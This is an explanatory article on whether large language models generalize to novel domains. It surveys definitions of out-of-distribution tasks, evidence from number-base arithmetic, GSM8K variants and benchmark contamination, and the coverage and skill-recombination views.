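# How far large language models transfer to novel domains

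## What transfer to a novel domain means, and why it is hard to measure

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one small piece, or token, at a time. These models now write software, solve hard mathematical problems and answer questions about medicine and law. Researchers disagree about why they succeed at such a range of tasks. The models may have an ability that carries over to subjects they were not trained on, or their training may have included something close to nearly everything that people ask of them. If ability carries over, a gain in mathematics or programming should bring gains elsewhere. Otherwise, each new domain needs its own training data.

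### How a model is made and tested

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they feed a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token better. In fine-tuning, they adjust the weights further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set, such as pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and the training software makes the attempts that earn a reward more probable. When the reward comes from an automatic check that the answer is correct (the sum is right, the program passes its tests), developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning or reinforcement learning under study.

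A model's weights stay fixed after training, but it can still adapt to a task from instructions, examples or feedback in the prompt. This is called in-context learning, and its effect ends when the prompt is removed. A test also involves a harness, the software around the model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools. Adding twenty-digit numbers is trivial if the harness includes a calculator, so a score always reflects both the model and the harness.

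A model's training distribution is the range of text and tasks it was trained on and how often each appears. A task is out-of-distribution if it is rare or absent in the training data. Coverage is the extent to which the training data contain examples close to the test task. Contamination is a more specific problem, in which the training data contain the test items themselves or close variants of them. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task that results from training on another. Good performance at both chess and contract law does not by itself show transfer. To show it, someone has to train a model on one of them and compare its performance on the other with the base model's.

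A failed first attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because models generate text with some randomness and another attempt may succeed. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N sampled attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a problem that a model solves one time in ten has a 97% chance of being solved within 32 attempts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a large set of arithmetic problems. The smallest model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first attempt and 98% within 32. The same model solved no base-7 multiplication problems with seven or more digits within 32 attempts.

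### Kinds of novelty

A task can be new in different ways, as addition shows. A model may never have seen 75 + 48, and to get 123 it must then apply what worked on other numbers. Adding longer numbers, such as ten-digit ones, uses the same column method but is harder, because there are more columns and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong.

Changing the number base changes the rules of addition. Base 9 has no digit 9, and a column carries at nine instead of ten. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) includes a base-9 sum in which 5 + 8 gives 14, 7 + 4 plus the carried 1 gives 13, and the answer is 134.

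An invented operation defined only in the prompt is even further from ordinary addition. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, includes an operator that subtracts the second number from the first if their product is positive and otherwise adds them. Applied to 75 and 48, it gives 27. The model has to take the rule from the prompt, although the parts of the rule (subtract, add, check a sign) are all familiar. Compositional generalization means solving a new combination of parts that each appeared in training. Another case would be a long sum in base 9, for a model trained on short sums in base 9 and long sums in base 10.

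Some of these kinds of novelty are harder than others, and combining them increases the difficulty. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on numbers of one to ten digits. All eight solved every base-10 addition problem within 32 attempts, but on average they failed to solve 40% of base-7 multiplication problems. One model with 7 billion parameters failed to solve 6% of the base-7 multiplication problems with three-digit numbers and 74% of those with four-digit numbers. The experiment limited each attempt to about 10,000 tokens, so some failures may have occurred because the models ran out of room to finish the working, not because the base was unfamiliar.

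A whole domain can also be new, as with an unfamiliar game or a language with little written text. Vocabulary, goals and standards of success may then all change at once. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who asks about a new drug in an unfamiliar group of patients. Arithmetic experiments change one thing at a time, so their results are easy to interpret, but it is unclear how far they extend to cases like this.

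### New to whom?

In all of these cases, novelty means novelty for the model. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that this is not enough. He distinguished skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A pocket calculator, for example, adds perfectly but cannot learn. Developers can give a system skill at any fixed task by supplying enough training data or building in enough prior knowledge, so skill gained this way is weak evidence of how the system would handle a different task.

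Chollet therefore distinguished two standards. System-centric generalization means handling situations that the system has not encountered. Developer-aware generalization means handling situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. Suppose a company expects a test of base-9 addition and trains its model on a million base-9 sums. The sums in the test may all be new to the model, but the company has prepared it for the task. For the same reason, Chollet argued that adding tasks to a public benchmark does not make it a measure of generality, since developers can prepare for all of them. He designed the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI with developer-aware generalization in mind.

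Chollet also ranked generalization by how far new situations are from earlier ones. Local generalization covers new cases of a known task, such as new pairs of numbers to add. Broad generalization covers unforeseen situations across a category of related tasks. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that intelligence reduces to it. The question of transfer does not depend on settling that. It depends on Chollet's point that a high score has two possible sources and that the score alone does not identify which one produced it.

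His stricter standard has become harder to meet. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 argues that laboratories no longer need the test items to prepare for a test, because they can commission or generate data from a description of the kind of task. If so, a benchmark can be familiar to developers even when all its questions are secret.

### Rare cases and cases outside the range

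*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026), a study of program synthesis, uses statistical terms to describe distance from the training data more exactly. It distinguishes shifts in density from shifts in support, and measures both. The support of a distribution is the set of cases to which it gives a probability above zero. In a density shift, the training and test distributions have the same support but different frequencies. For example, a model might train on sums of up to six digits, nearly all of them with two, and then be tested mostly on six-digit sums. In a support shift, the test cases lie outside the training support, as seven-digit sums would for this model.

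The distinction is clear when an experimenter has generated the training data. It is much less clear for a model pretrained on a large part of the public internet, where almost no kind of task has a probability of exactly zero; even addition in base 9 appears in some textbook. Wang and colleagues suggest using a threshold instead, so that an input x is out-of-distribution for a training stage k if, for example, its probability under the data of that stage, p_k(x), is below a cutoff τ_k. This fits large models better, but whether an input counts as out-of-distribution then depends on the choice of cutoff.

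### Obstacles to measurement

Applying any such definition requires knowing the training data, which the companies behind the leading models keep secret and which is often undisclosed even for models with public weights. Voigt and colleagues point out that without the data, nobody can measure how far a test item is from what the model saw. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the risk that a language model will look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data. Some benchmarks use only problems published after a model's training ended. This excludes exact copies, but a new problem can still closely resemble an old one.

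Experimenters can get around the secrecy by training a small model on data they control. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 25 million parameters on simple stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so that they could treat any misspelled word as outside its training distribution. The method gives clear results for the small model, but it cannot show whether they hold for a model thousands of times larger with far more varied training.

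Even if every company published its training data, "out-of-distribution" would have no absolute meaning, and a claim that uses the term is incomplete until it states a reference distribution. Wang and colleagues observe that this reference can differ by training stage. A programming request in an odd format may be common in the pretraining data but rare in the fine-tuning data, in which case a bad response reflects trouble with following instructions, not a lack of knowledge. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, makes the related point that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data depends on the model and is ill-defined when training draws on open-ended data.

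Typing errors illustrate the problem. Suresh and colleagues also put single-character typos into the questions of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typo. A misspelled question is out-of-distribution relative to printed exams, but it is hard to see how it could be relative to the web, which is full of misspellings.

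*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a model has to adapt even to the scoring rule. In one problem that Liu and colleagues describe, the model must add 5 and 6 in base 7, where the correct answer is 14. A model that answers 11 has added correctly in base 10 but scores zero.

Some tasks are new in wording but familiar in method. *Semantic Deception* (2025) presents additions of three to five digits in invented symbols, with a dictionary in the prompt. The text looks unlike anything in a training set, but once translated, the task is school arithmetic. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) instead keeps the text of well-known school word problems and redefines the four arithmetic signs for each problem, so that a plus sign may mean "add the two numbers and subtract 2". A memorized answer no longer works, but a model that substitutes the definitions correctly has only ordinary arithmetic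 left to do. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested that year's models on two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. They acknowledged that base-9 addition "is not a novel concept". Their narrower aim was to test whether a model has a general method for addition, which should work about equally well in every base. A drop outside base 10 suggests that the model's procedures are tied to the usual case. Across their 11 kinds of task, they consistently found lower scores on the unfamiliar versions, though these scores mostly stayed above chance.

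Failures are also ambiguous. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, OpenAI's o3-mini correctly explained how to apply a chain of operators, one of them invented, and then forgot the last step, an ordinary subtraction. In *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 got one digit wrong when adding 411 and 421200 in base 5. Both errors look more like slips in carrying out the steps, which people also make, than failures to understand the new rule. A model may also fail because it misread the instructions. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked the model a much simpler question under the same rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. If it answers that correctly and still adds wrongly, misreading is an unlikely explanation.

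### Whether one test predicts another

Even if any single test can be disputed, agreement among several might be informative. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether success on one out-of-distribution test predicts success on another. They used natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They fine-tuned models from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on at most 128 examples from one of two standard datasets. They measured accuracy at many points during fine-tuning, on the dataset used for training and on seven others, some designed so that superficial shortcuts fail.

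Scores on two tests may rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task as a whole. The researchers therefore removed that common factor. For each outside test d they fitted a curve f that predicts the score on d from the score on the training dataset at the same moment t, and kept the remainder:

e(d, t) = score(d, t) − f(score on the training dataset at t)

They then correlated the remainders for each pair of tests. A positive correlation means that models that do better than expected on one test tend to do so on the other.

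They found no general pattern. Two tests could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and neither larger models nor a different training dataset made the correlations consistently stronger. Which model appears to generalize better can also depend on the test. After fine-tuning on the same dataset, the largest OPT model scored 77% on a test built from science exam questions and 50%, which is chance, on a test built from scrambled paraphrases. The largest OLMo2 model scored 61% and 70%, respectively.

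The study covers one task and fairly small models, and its method discards any improvement that also appears on the training dataset. Its result is therefore compatible with better models being better nearly everywhere, and the largest OPT model did beat the smaller ones on most of the tests. Boglioni and colleagues also could not establish whether the test sets had been in the pretraining data. OLMo2's data are public, but searching such a large collection proved harder than they had expected. The result is still evidence against the common inference that a model with one good score on unfamiliar material can handle unfamiliar material in general.

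### Three views

There are three competing views of why large language models can do so many things, and they predict different results in a new domain. The first is that the training data covers many domains, so models should do better where it contains more similar material and worse where it contains little. The second is that models recombine skills they already have, so they should succeed in a new domain if some new combination of those skills is enough, and fail if the domain requires a skill they didn't learn in training. The third is that sufficiently diverse training produces general rules, so models should still perform well where similar material is scarce, and training in one domain should improve performance in others.

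## The view that breadth reflects coverage of training data

On the coverage view, a large language model does well in many fields because its training data cover those fields. People have already written answers to much of what users ask, or to similar questions, and a model trained on most of that writing can work from those examples. Such a model would seem general to nearly everyone who used it. Its limits would appear only where it lacked similar examples, which might seldom happen with enough training data.

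### Interpolation and its limits

Jeremy Howard, a pioneer of language models who taught the fast.ai online course on machine learning, explained this view in full on a podcast in March 2026. *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* (2026) collects lightly edited excerpts. Howard compares a model to a curve fitted to data, but in far more dimensions. The curve can be very accurate between the data points (interpolation), but the data don't constrain it beyond them (extrapolation). For example, the curve x − x³/6 stays within 0.01 of a sine wave for every x from 0 to 1, but by x = 6 it has fallen to −30, while the sine wave stays between −1 and 1.

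Howard concedes that interpolation can go very far when the training data cover most of human knowledge, and that nobody yet knows how far. His example is a C compiler (a program that translates C source code into machine instructions) that Anthropic had its model Claude write in the language Rust, without access to the source code of any existing compiler. Howard considers this interpolation because the training data contained a great deal of Rust and many copies of LLVM, the compiler framework that Chris Lattner created. According to Howard, Lattner found that Claude's compiler has a design mistake that he had made himself and that no other compiler shares. If so, that is good evidence of copying, since an independent designer would be unlikely to make the same unusual mistake, but it is weaker evidence that the rest of the compiler was copied.

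His other evidence comes from his own work in research and development. He reports that several times a day, a model that has been very clever suddenly fails to grasp basic premises, and he takes this to mean that the conversation has left the training data. When he asks for a design unlike existing ones, he gets something that superficially resembles an existing design. He adds that models "only pretend to be intelligent", but that this does not matter for a great many tasks, as long as the pretence works.

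The curve-fitting comparison assumes part of what is in dispute. Fitting a sine function to the same points, instead of a cubic, would give a curve that stays correct however far it is extended. How well a model extrapolates likewise depends on whether training has led it to the right kind of rule, and the comparison cannot show whether it has.

Howard counts recombinations of existing texts as inside the training distribution, and one commenter on the post objects that this makes it hard to say what lies outside. Anyone can say after a failure that the task was too far outside the distribution, but "this explains nothing unless the failures can be predicted in advance". The commenter finds that most failures happen instead because the model lacks information about the problem and about what the user needs. When he supplies that information at length, the model often matches or exceeds his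 competence. On his account, Howard's novel projects would go badly partly because they take the most explaining.

### Breadth bought one domain at a time

The coverage Howard describes came from the text of the internet. Several prominent researchers and commentators say that developers now deliberately add more through reinforcement learning. Developers build or buy environments, software that sets tasks of a certain kind and checks the results.

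In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence said he hears that every company has teams that create new environments and add them to the training mix. He suspects that these teams often take their ideas from the benchmarks on which the company wants to look good at its next release. This would help explain why a model can score very well on hard tests but introduce a second bug when a user asks it to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

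Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, working through every problem and memorizing every technique, with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He argued that models are a more extreme version of the first student, since developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. Patel suggested that pretraining might be the same thing at a larger scale, with the 10,000 hours already in the data for every subject. Sutskever replied that pretraining is hard to reason about, because when a model makes a mistake, nobody can easily tell whether the data happened to give less support on that point.

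In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel argues that AI companies' spending on training environments would be pointless if models learned as people do. A whole supply chain now sells environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, but people do not need to rehearse every piece of software they might one day use. He also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the progress on benchmarks to billions of dollars paid to doctors and other experts for questions and worked answers aimed at the abilities being tested.

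Patel considers the objection that teaching a skill once, in training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it again for each customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks that most jobs depend on skills particular to one company or one day. His example is a biologist who judges whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that nobody would build a training pipeline for each small judgement in each laboratory.

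Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that a benchmark with automatic scoring is already almost a training environment, so teams build environments close to it and the model improves in that small region. "Training on the test set is a new art form," he added. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* (2026), a summary of a later talk, cites the jump in chess ability from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as a case where ability followed the data. Karpathy describes the resulting abilities as uneven, since a model that can rework a 100,000-line program also advises him to walk to the car wash.

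All of this is testimony, some of it second-hand, and none of these people has published the training records that would confirm it. The spending suggests that developers expect data from a domain to improve a model in that domain more reliably than data from elsewhere. But it is also compatible with a good deal of transfer, because a company might pay for the last ten points of accuracy even if the first fifty came from transfer. Sutskever himself says that more pretraining made models better at everything, more or less uniformly.

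### Accuracy that follows frequency

Counting training examples can provide at least some of the advance predictions the commenter demanded. If a model works from similar examples, it should do better on whichever of two equally difficult tasks has more examples in its training data.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on models from EleutherAI, a research group that had made its training text public. They counted how often each number occurred in the text, then gave the models arithmetic problems with a few worked examples in the prompt. The largest model, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is rarer in the text. Across their tasks, the gap in accuracy between the most frequent tenth of terms and the least frequent tenth sometimes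 exceeded 70 points.

The long multiplication method that children learn works equally well for 23 and 24, so a model that had learned it should be almost equally accurate on both. But the study is correlational. Razeghi and colleagues did not retrain a model with the frequencies changed, and common numbers may be easier for other reasons (24 is even and has many factors). The models were also small by later standards.

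McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from numbers to whole tasks and answers in *Embers of Autoregression*. They argued that a model trained to predict text should be sensitive to how probable a piece of text is, even when probability has no bearing on the problem. One of their tests was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding reverses the shift in the same way for every message, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one. It also did better with a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than with shifts that are rare in writing.

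Bayes' rule suggests how this could happen:

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer except the correct one, so the second factor has no influence. For an unreliable decoder, the second factor can change the answer. Suppose the decoder's reading of the letters favours a rare word over a common one by 5 to 1, but the common word is 100 times as frequent in writing. The common word then wins by 20 to 1. People read bad handwriting in a similar way, and it is usually sensible. Sensitivity to frequency therefore does not prove that a model has no general method, because a general method carried out unreliably, combined with strong expectations about what people write, would give the same pattern.

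The gap should then shrink as models become more reliable, and to some extent it has. McCoy and colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). They found large gains on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. On the cipher, however, accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and o1 used fewer tokens when the answer or the task was more probable. Several generations of models have followed o1, so these percentages may not describe current ones.

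### Familiar tasks with one thing changed

Another way to test the view is to alter a task that models do well so that the usual answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues did this with number bases, among other things. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, but a model that gives this answer in base 9 has used a digit that does not exist in that base. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, which is written 10, so the right-hand column gets 0 and 1 is carried. The left-hand column is then 2 + 6 + 1, again nine, so the answer is 100.

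GPT-4, the strongest model in that study, was almost perfect in base 10 and far less accurate in base 9. It generally did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. This fits the coverage view well, since base 8 is no easier than base 9 for someone who knows the general method. Rarely used programming languages allow a similar comparison.

Later results in other bases are more mixed. The smallest model that Liu and colleagues tested usually failed at three-digit addition in base 7 on the first attempt, but solved nearly all the problems within 32 attempts. Random guessing would almost never produce a correct three-digit answer in so few attempts, so the model must be able to carry out the unfamiliar procedure, even though it does not do so by default.

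Some readers of Howard's interview reply that people also do poorly outside what they have learned, and that this is less obvious because people have learned such different things. Few adults, for example, could add quickly in base 9. Sutskever argues that people generalize better than models. He says evolution might explain why people are so robust at walking or seeing, but it cannot have prepared them for mathematics and programming, which they learn from far less data than models need. Both claims can be true, because a person may be slow and error-prone in base 9 for the first ten minutes and reliable after an hour, whereas a model's weights do not change during the test. The experiments on number bases did not give people and models the same problems under the same conditions, so they do not settle how the two compare.

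School word problems provide a larger body of evidence. Much of it concerns GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems that OpenAI released in 2021 and that quickly became a standard test. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of its test problems into templates. In one template, a child has building blocks, stuffed animals, toy rings and balls, and the reader must work out the number of balls from the total and the other three numbers. With 31 blocks, 8 animals, 9 rings and 62 toys in all, the answer is 14. The paper varied the names and numbers to make 50 versions of each template, or 5,000 problems in all.

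Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. The loss was under one point for GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, and about nine points for one of the weakest, a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Small differences are hard to interpret because, with 100 original problems and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points. New numbers can also make a sum harder, since 157 + 86 gives more opportunities for error than 15 + 8. The weaker models' losses are too large and too consistent to be only noise, but harder arithmetic probably explains part of them.

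The same researchers got much larger drops by adding a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points among the weaker models, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, an early version of o1. A model that matches the problem to similar ones would make this mistake, because nearly every number in a school problem is there to be used, but a pupil who has learned the same convention might make it too.

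GSM-Symbolic alters existing problems, but Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), at the data company Scale AI, had people write new ones. Their benchmark, GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, has about 1,200 problems, written without help from language models and matched to GSM8K in difficulty. A model whose GSM8K score reflected memorized answers should do worse on GSM1k. The worst-affected models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k in the revised version of the study, and several families of models did worse at nearly every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger gaps, which suggests partial memorization. The leading models of the time showed little or no gap.

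In these studies, the drop is nearly always smaller in stronger models. When Suresh and colleagues introduced typing errors into MMLU, the stronger model's score also fell less. Someone who holds the coverage view can answer that the stronger models had more training data, so their data was already closer to the altered questions. This may well be right, but no one can check it without the data.

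### Near-duplicates of test questions

GSM1k rules out memorized answers because its word problems are newly written, but they may still have the same structure as thousands of old ones. The benchmark doesn't show whether models were trained on problems that differ only in wording. Researchers need a model with public training data to check this.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for semantic duplicates of test items. They count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the wording or programming language differs. For example, one test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, such as turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The training data contained another function that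 did the same thing in a different way.

The search covered all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A separate model converted each passage to a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers then compared each test item's vector a with each training vector b by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

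The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Passages with similar vectors often cover the same topic but solve different problems, so a language model then judged whether the closest candidates were duplicates. On 190 pairs that the researchers labeled, the model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It missed more of the duplicates in which one problem was only a special case of the other, so the counts are probably too low.

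Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Olmo 3's developers had tried to remove test items from the data, as other companies do, but their filters look for shared strings of text. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried published removal methods, the best would have removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates. All the methods together would have removed 11% of the Codeforces duplicates and under 1% of the MBPP duplicates. The researchers also found exact copies of about half of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The developers have since corrected this.

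Test questions can end up in training data without anyone cheating. A commenter who works at Google DeepMind writes in *Are the AI labs just cheating?* that the company takes the problem very seriously and has several defences against it, but that it is difficult to prevent because papers and blog posts can reproduce test questions. Companies now also deliberately generate rephrased training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues expect semantic duplicates to be more common in closed models.

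The presence of duplicates does not show how much they help. Easier Codeforces problems, for instance, were more likely to have one, so a model might do better on duplicated problems just because they are easy. To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, with reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on that half, the other half, and a related benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent.

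| Fine-tuning data | Before | Same half | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

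On MuSR, the model gained about 22 points on puzzles it had never seen in any form, but it gained almost nothing on TrueDetective, another set of mystery stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. The model had learned how to solve MuSR puzzles, beyond memorizing them, but had not become better at reasoning about stories in general. Fine-tuning on passages that merely resembled the test items in topic did not produce such gains, and it reduced accuracy on ZebraLogic to 22.9%.

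They also tried a more realistic amount of contamination, in which each duplicated item had 4 duplicates among 10,000 training examples. For Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, accuracy on the other half of MuSR was 10 to 11 points higher than after fine-tuning on clean data. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because fine-tuning on clean data lowered its accuracy.

This is the most direct recent evidence for the coverage view, but it has weaknesses that Spiesberger and colleagues point out. Olmo 3 scores only slightly above chance on TrueDetective, so a real improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there. ZebraLogic, which consists of logic puzzles, was paired with a benchmark of science questions. MBPP and HumanEval are the best of the three pairs because both consist of Python exercises and Olmo 3 was well above chance on each. The gain on MBPP carried over to HumanEval, where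 the score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger increase than on MBPP itself. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Still, transfer appeared in the pair best suited to detecting it, although only between two very similar kinds of task.

MuSR is also difficult for a strict version of the view to explain. The researchers found nothing like its puzzles in the post-training data or in the 1% of the pretraining data they sampled, yet Olmo 3 answered 66% of them correctly before any fine-tuning. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest of the pretraining data may contain similar puzzles. If it doesn't, the model answered the other questions by drawing on material that the search could not identify as similar to the test.

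Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains are confounded, but they say they are not claiming that the gains are illusory. They also acknowledge the objection that shallow generalization may be good enough for most uses if developers can bring all common tasks into the training data. Howard would agree about the common tasks, but the objection does not cover tasks that are uncommon or that nobody has thought of yet.

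### Small models with known training data

No search can establish that a large model's training data contain nothing like a given task. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small models from scratch on artificial data. They wanted to know whether the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, called chain-of-thought reasoning, reflect a general procedure or imitate steps seen in training.

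Zhao and colleagues used strings of letters and two operations. One shifts each letter along the alphabet, as in the cipher above, and the other moves the letters to new positions. Shifting APPLE by 13 gives NCCYR, and moving each letter one place to the right, with the last going to the front, gives RNCCY. The models learned to write out the result of each step. They were right essentially every time on combinations of operations that had appeared in training, but almost never on new combinations, even when each operation had appeared in other combinations. Accuracy also fell when strings or chains of steps were longer or shorter than in training, and when the researchers changed the prompt format. The models often produced a fluent series of steps that led to a wrong answer. A small amount of fine-tuning on a new combination restored accuracy, which Zhao and colleagues regard as extending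 the training distribution to one more case, not as a sign of general reasoning.

The researchers generated all the data, so they knew what was new to the models, but it is unclear how far the result extends. The main model had only four layers and was trained on no ordinary language. Its training covered two operations and a handful of combinations, so it could reach perfect training accuracy by learning each combination separately, and nothing in the training would have favoured a more general rule. A large model trains on a huge number of procedures, combined in many ways, and learning each combination separately may be harder than learning what they share.

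Large models have also not failed as badly as the small models, whose accuracy fell nearly to zero. GPT-4 was much worse in base 9 than in base 10 but still got many sums right, and o1-preview solved most of the word problems that contained a misleading remark. If large models could do only what their training data covered, and these variants lay outside it, their accuracy should also have fallen nearly to zero. Either the variants were closer to the training data than they appear, or the large models had learned something that the small ones had not.

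## The view that models recombine known skills

Large models may have learned separate skills that they can combine in ways that do not appear in their training data. Someone who can add, carry and count in base 9 can work out a base-9 sum without having seen one before, and a model might do the same. On this view, models go beyond their data through compositional generalization, but only as far as the skills they have learned allow.

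The recombination view and the coverage view predict different results when a model is tested on a combination that is absent from its training data but whose parts are each common there. The model should do badly if success depends on similar examples, but the missing combination should make little difference if models recombine skills. The two views are easy to confuse because Howard counts recombined texts as inside the training distribution.

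### A theory of skill combinations

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) gave a mathematical argument for why larger models might acquire such combinations. They treat language as a large set of skills and a much larger set of short texts, each of which requires a few skills picked at random. One example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who feared violence, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, follow the word "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations. Arora and Goyal define a model's competence on a skill as the share of comprehension questions it answers correctly on texts that require that skill, and its competence on a group of skills as the share it answers correctly on texts that require the whole group.

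The theory links competence to prediction loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Some loss is unavoidable because several words could often come next. The rest is called excess loss, and Arora and Goyal assume that it closely tracks the model's errors on comprehension questions. They also assume, based on published measurements, that excess loss falls by about half when a model and its training data both grow tenfold.

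Arora and Goyal prove that after a tenfold increase in model size, the minimum competence they can guarantee on pairs of skills equals the minimum they could guarantee on single skills before it. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four. Their argument joins texts in pairs and counts a pair as wrong if the model errs on either text. If a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts and one ten times larger makes mistakes on 5%, the larger model gets at most 10% of the pairs wrong. That is the smaller model's error rate on single texts, but each pair requires twice as many skills.

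A set of 1,000 skills contains about 41 billion groups of four (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 / 24). When the possible combinations far outnumber the training texts, a model that is competent on even a tenth of the combinations must be competent on some that it never saw in training.

The guarantee requires texts that mix skills at random, which real texts do only partly. Arora and Goyal also point out that their measure of competence does not capture out-of-distribution generalization, because the test texts come from the same distribution as the training texts. Their result therefore applies to combinations that could have come up in training but happened not to. It gives no reason to expect success when the mix of skills changes, and it does not explain how a model combines skills.

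### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the counting argument into a test called *Skill-Mix*. They listed 101 language skills that Wikipedia covers, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P"), and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. They then picked k skills and one topic at random and asked a model to write a short text on the topic using all the skills.

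When asked for a text on duelling that showed four skills, GPT-4 wrote in the voice of a boastful duellist. He calls the duel a dance with steel (a metaphor) and says his victory is as certain as an object's fall (everyday physics). He reasons that he must be nimble because most famous duellists are (a statistical syllogism), and claims that only uneven ground could defeat him (self-serving bias). When the researchers tried four-skill questions themselves, each took them more than seven minutes.

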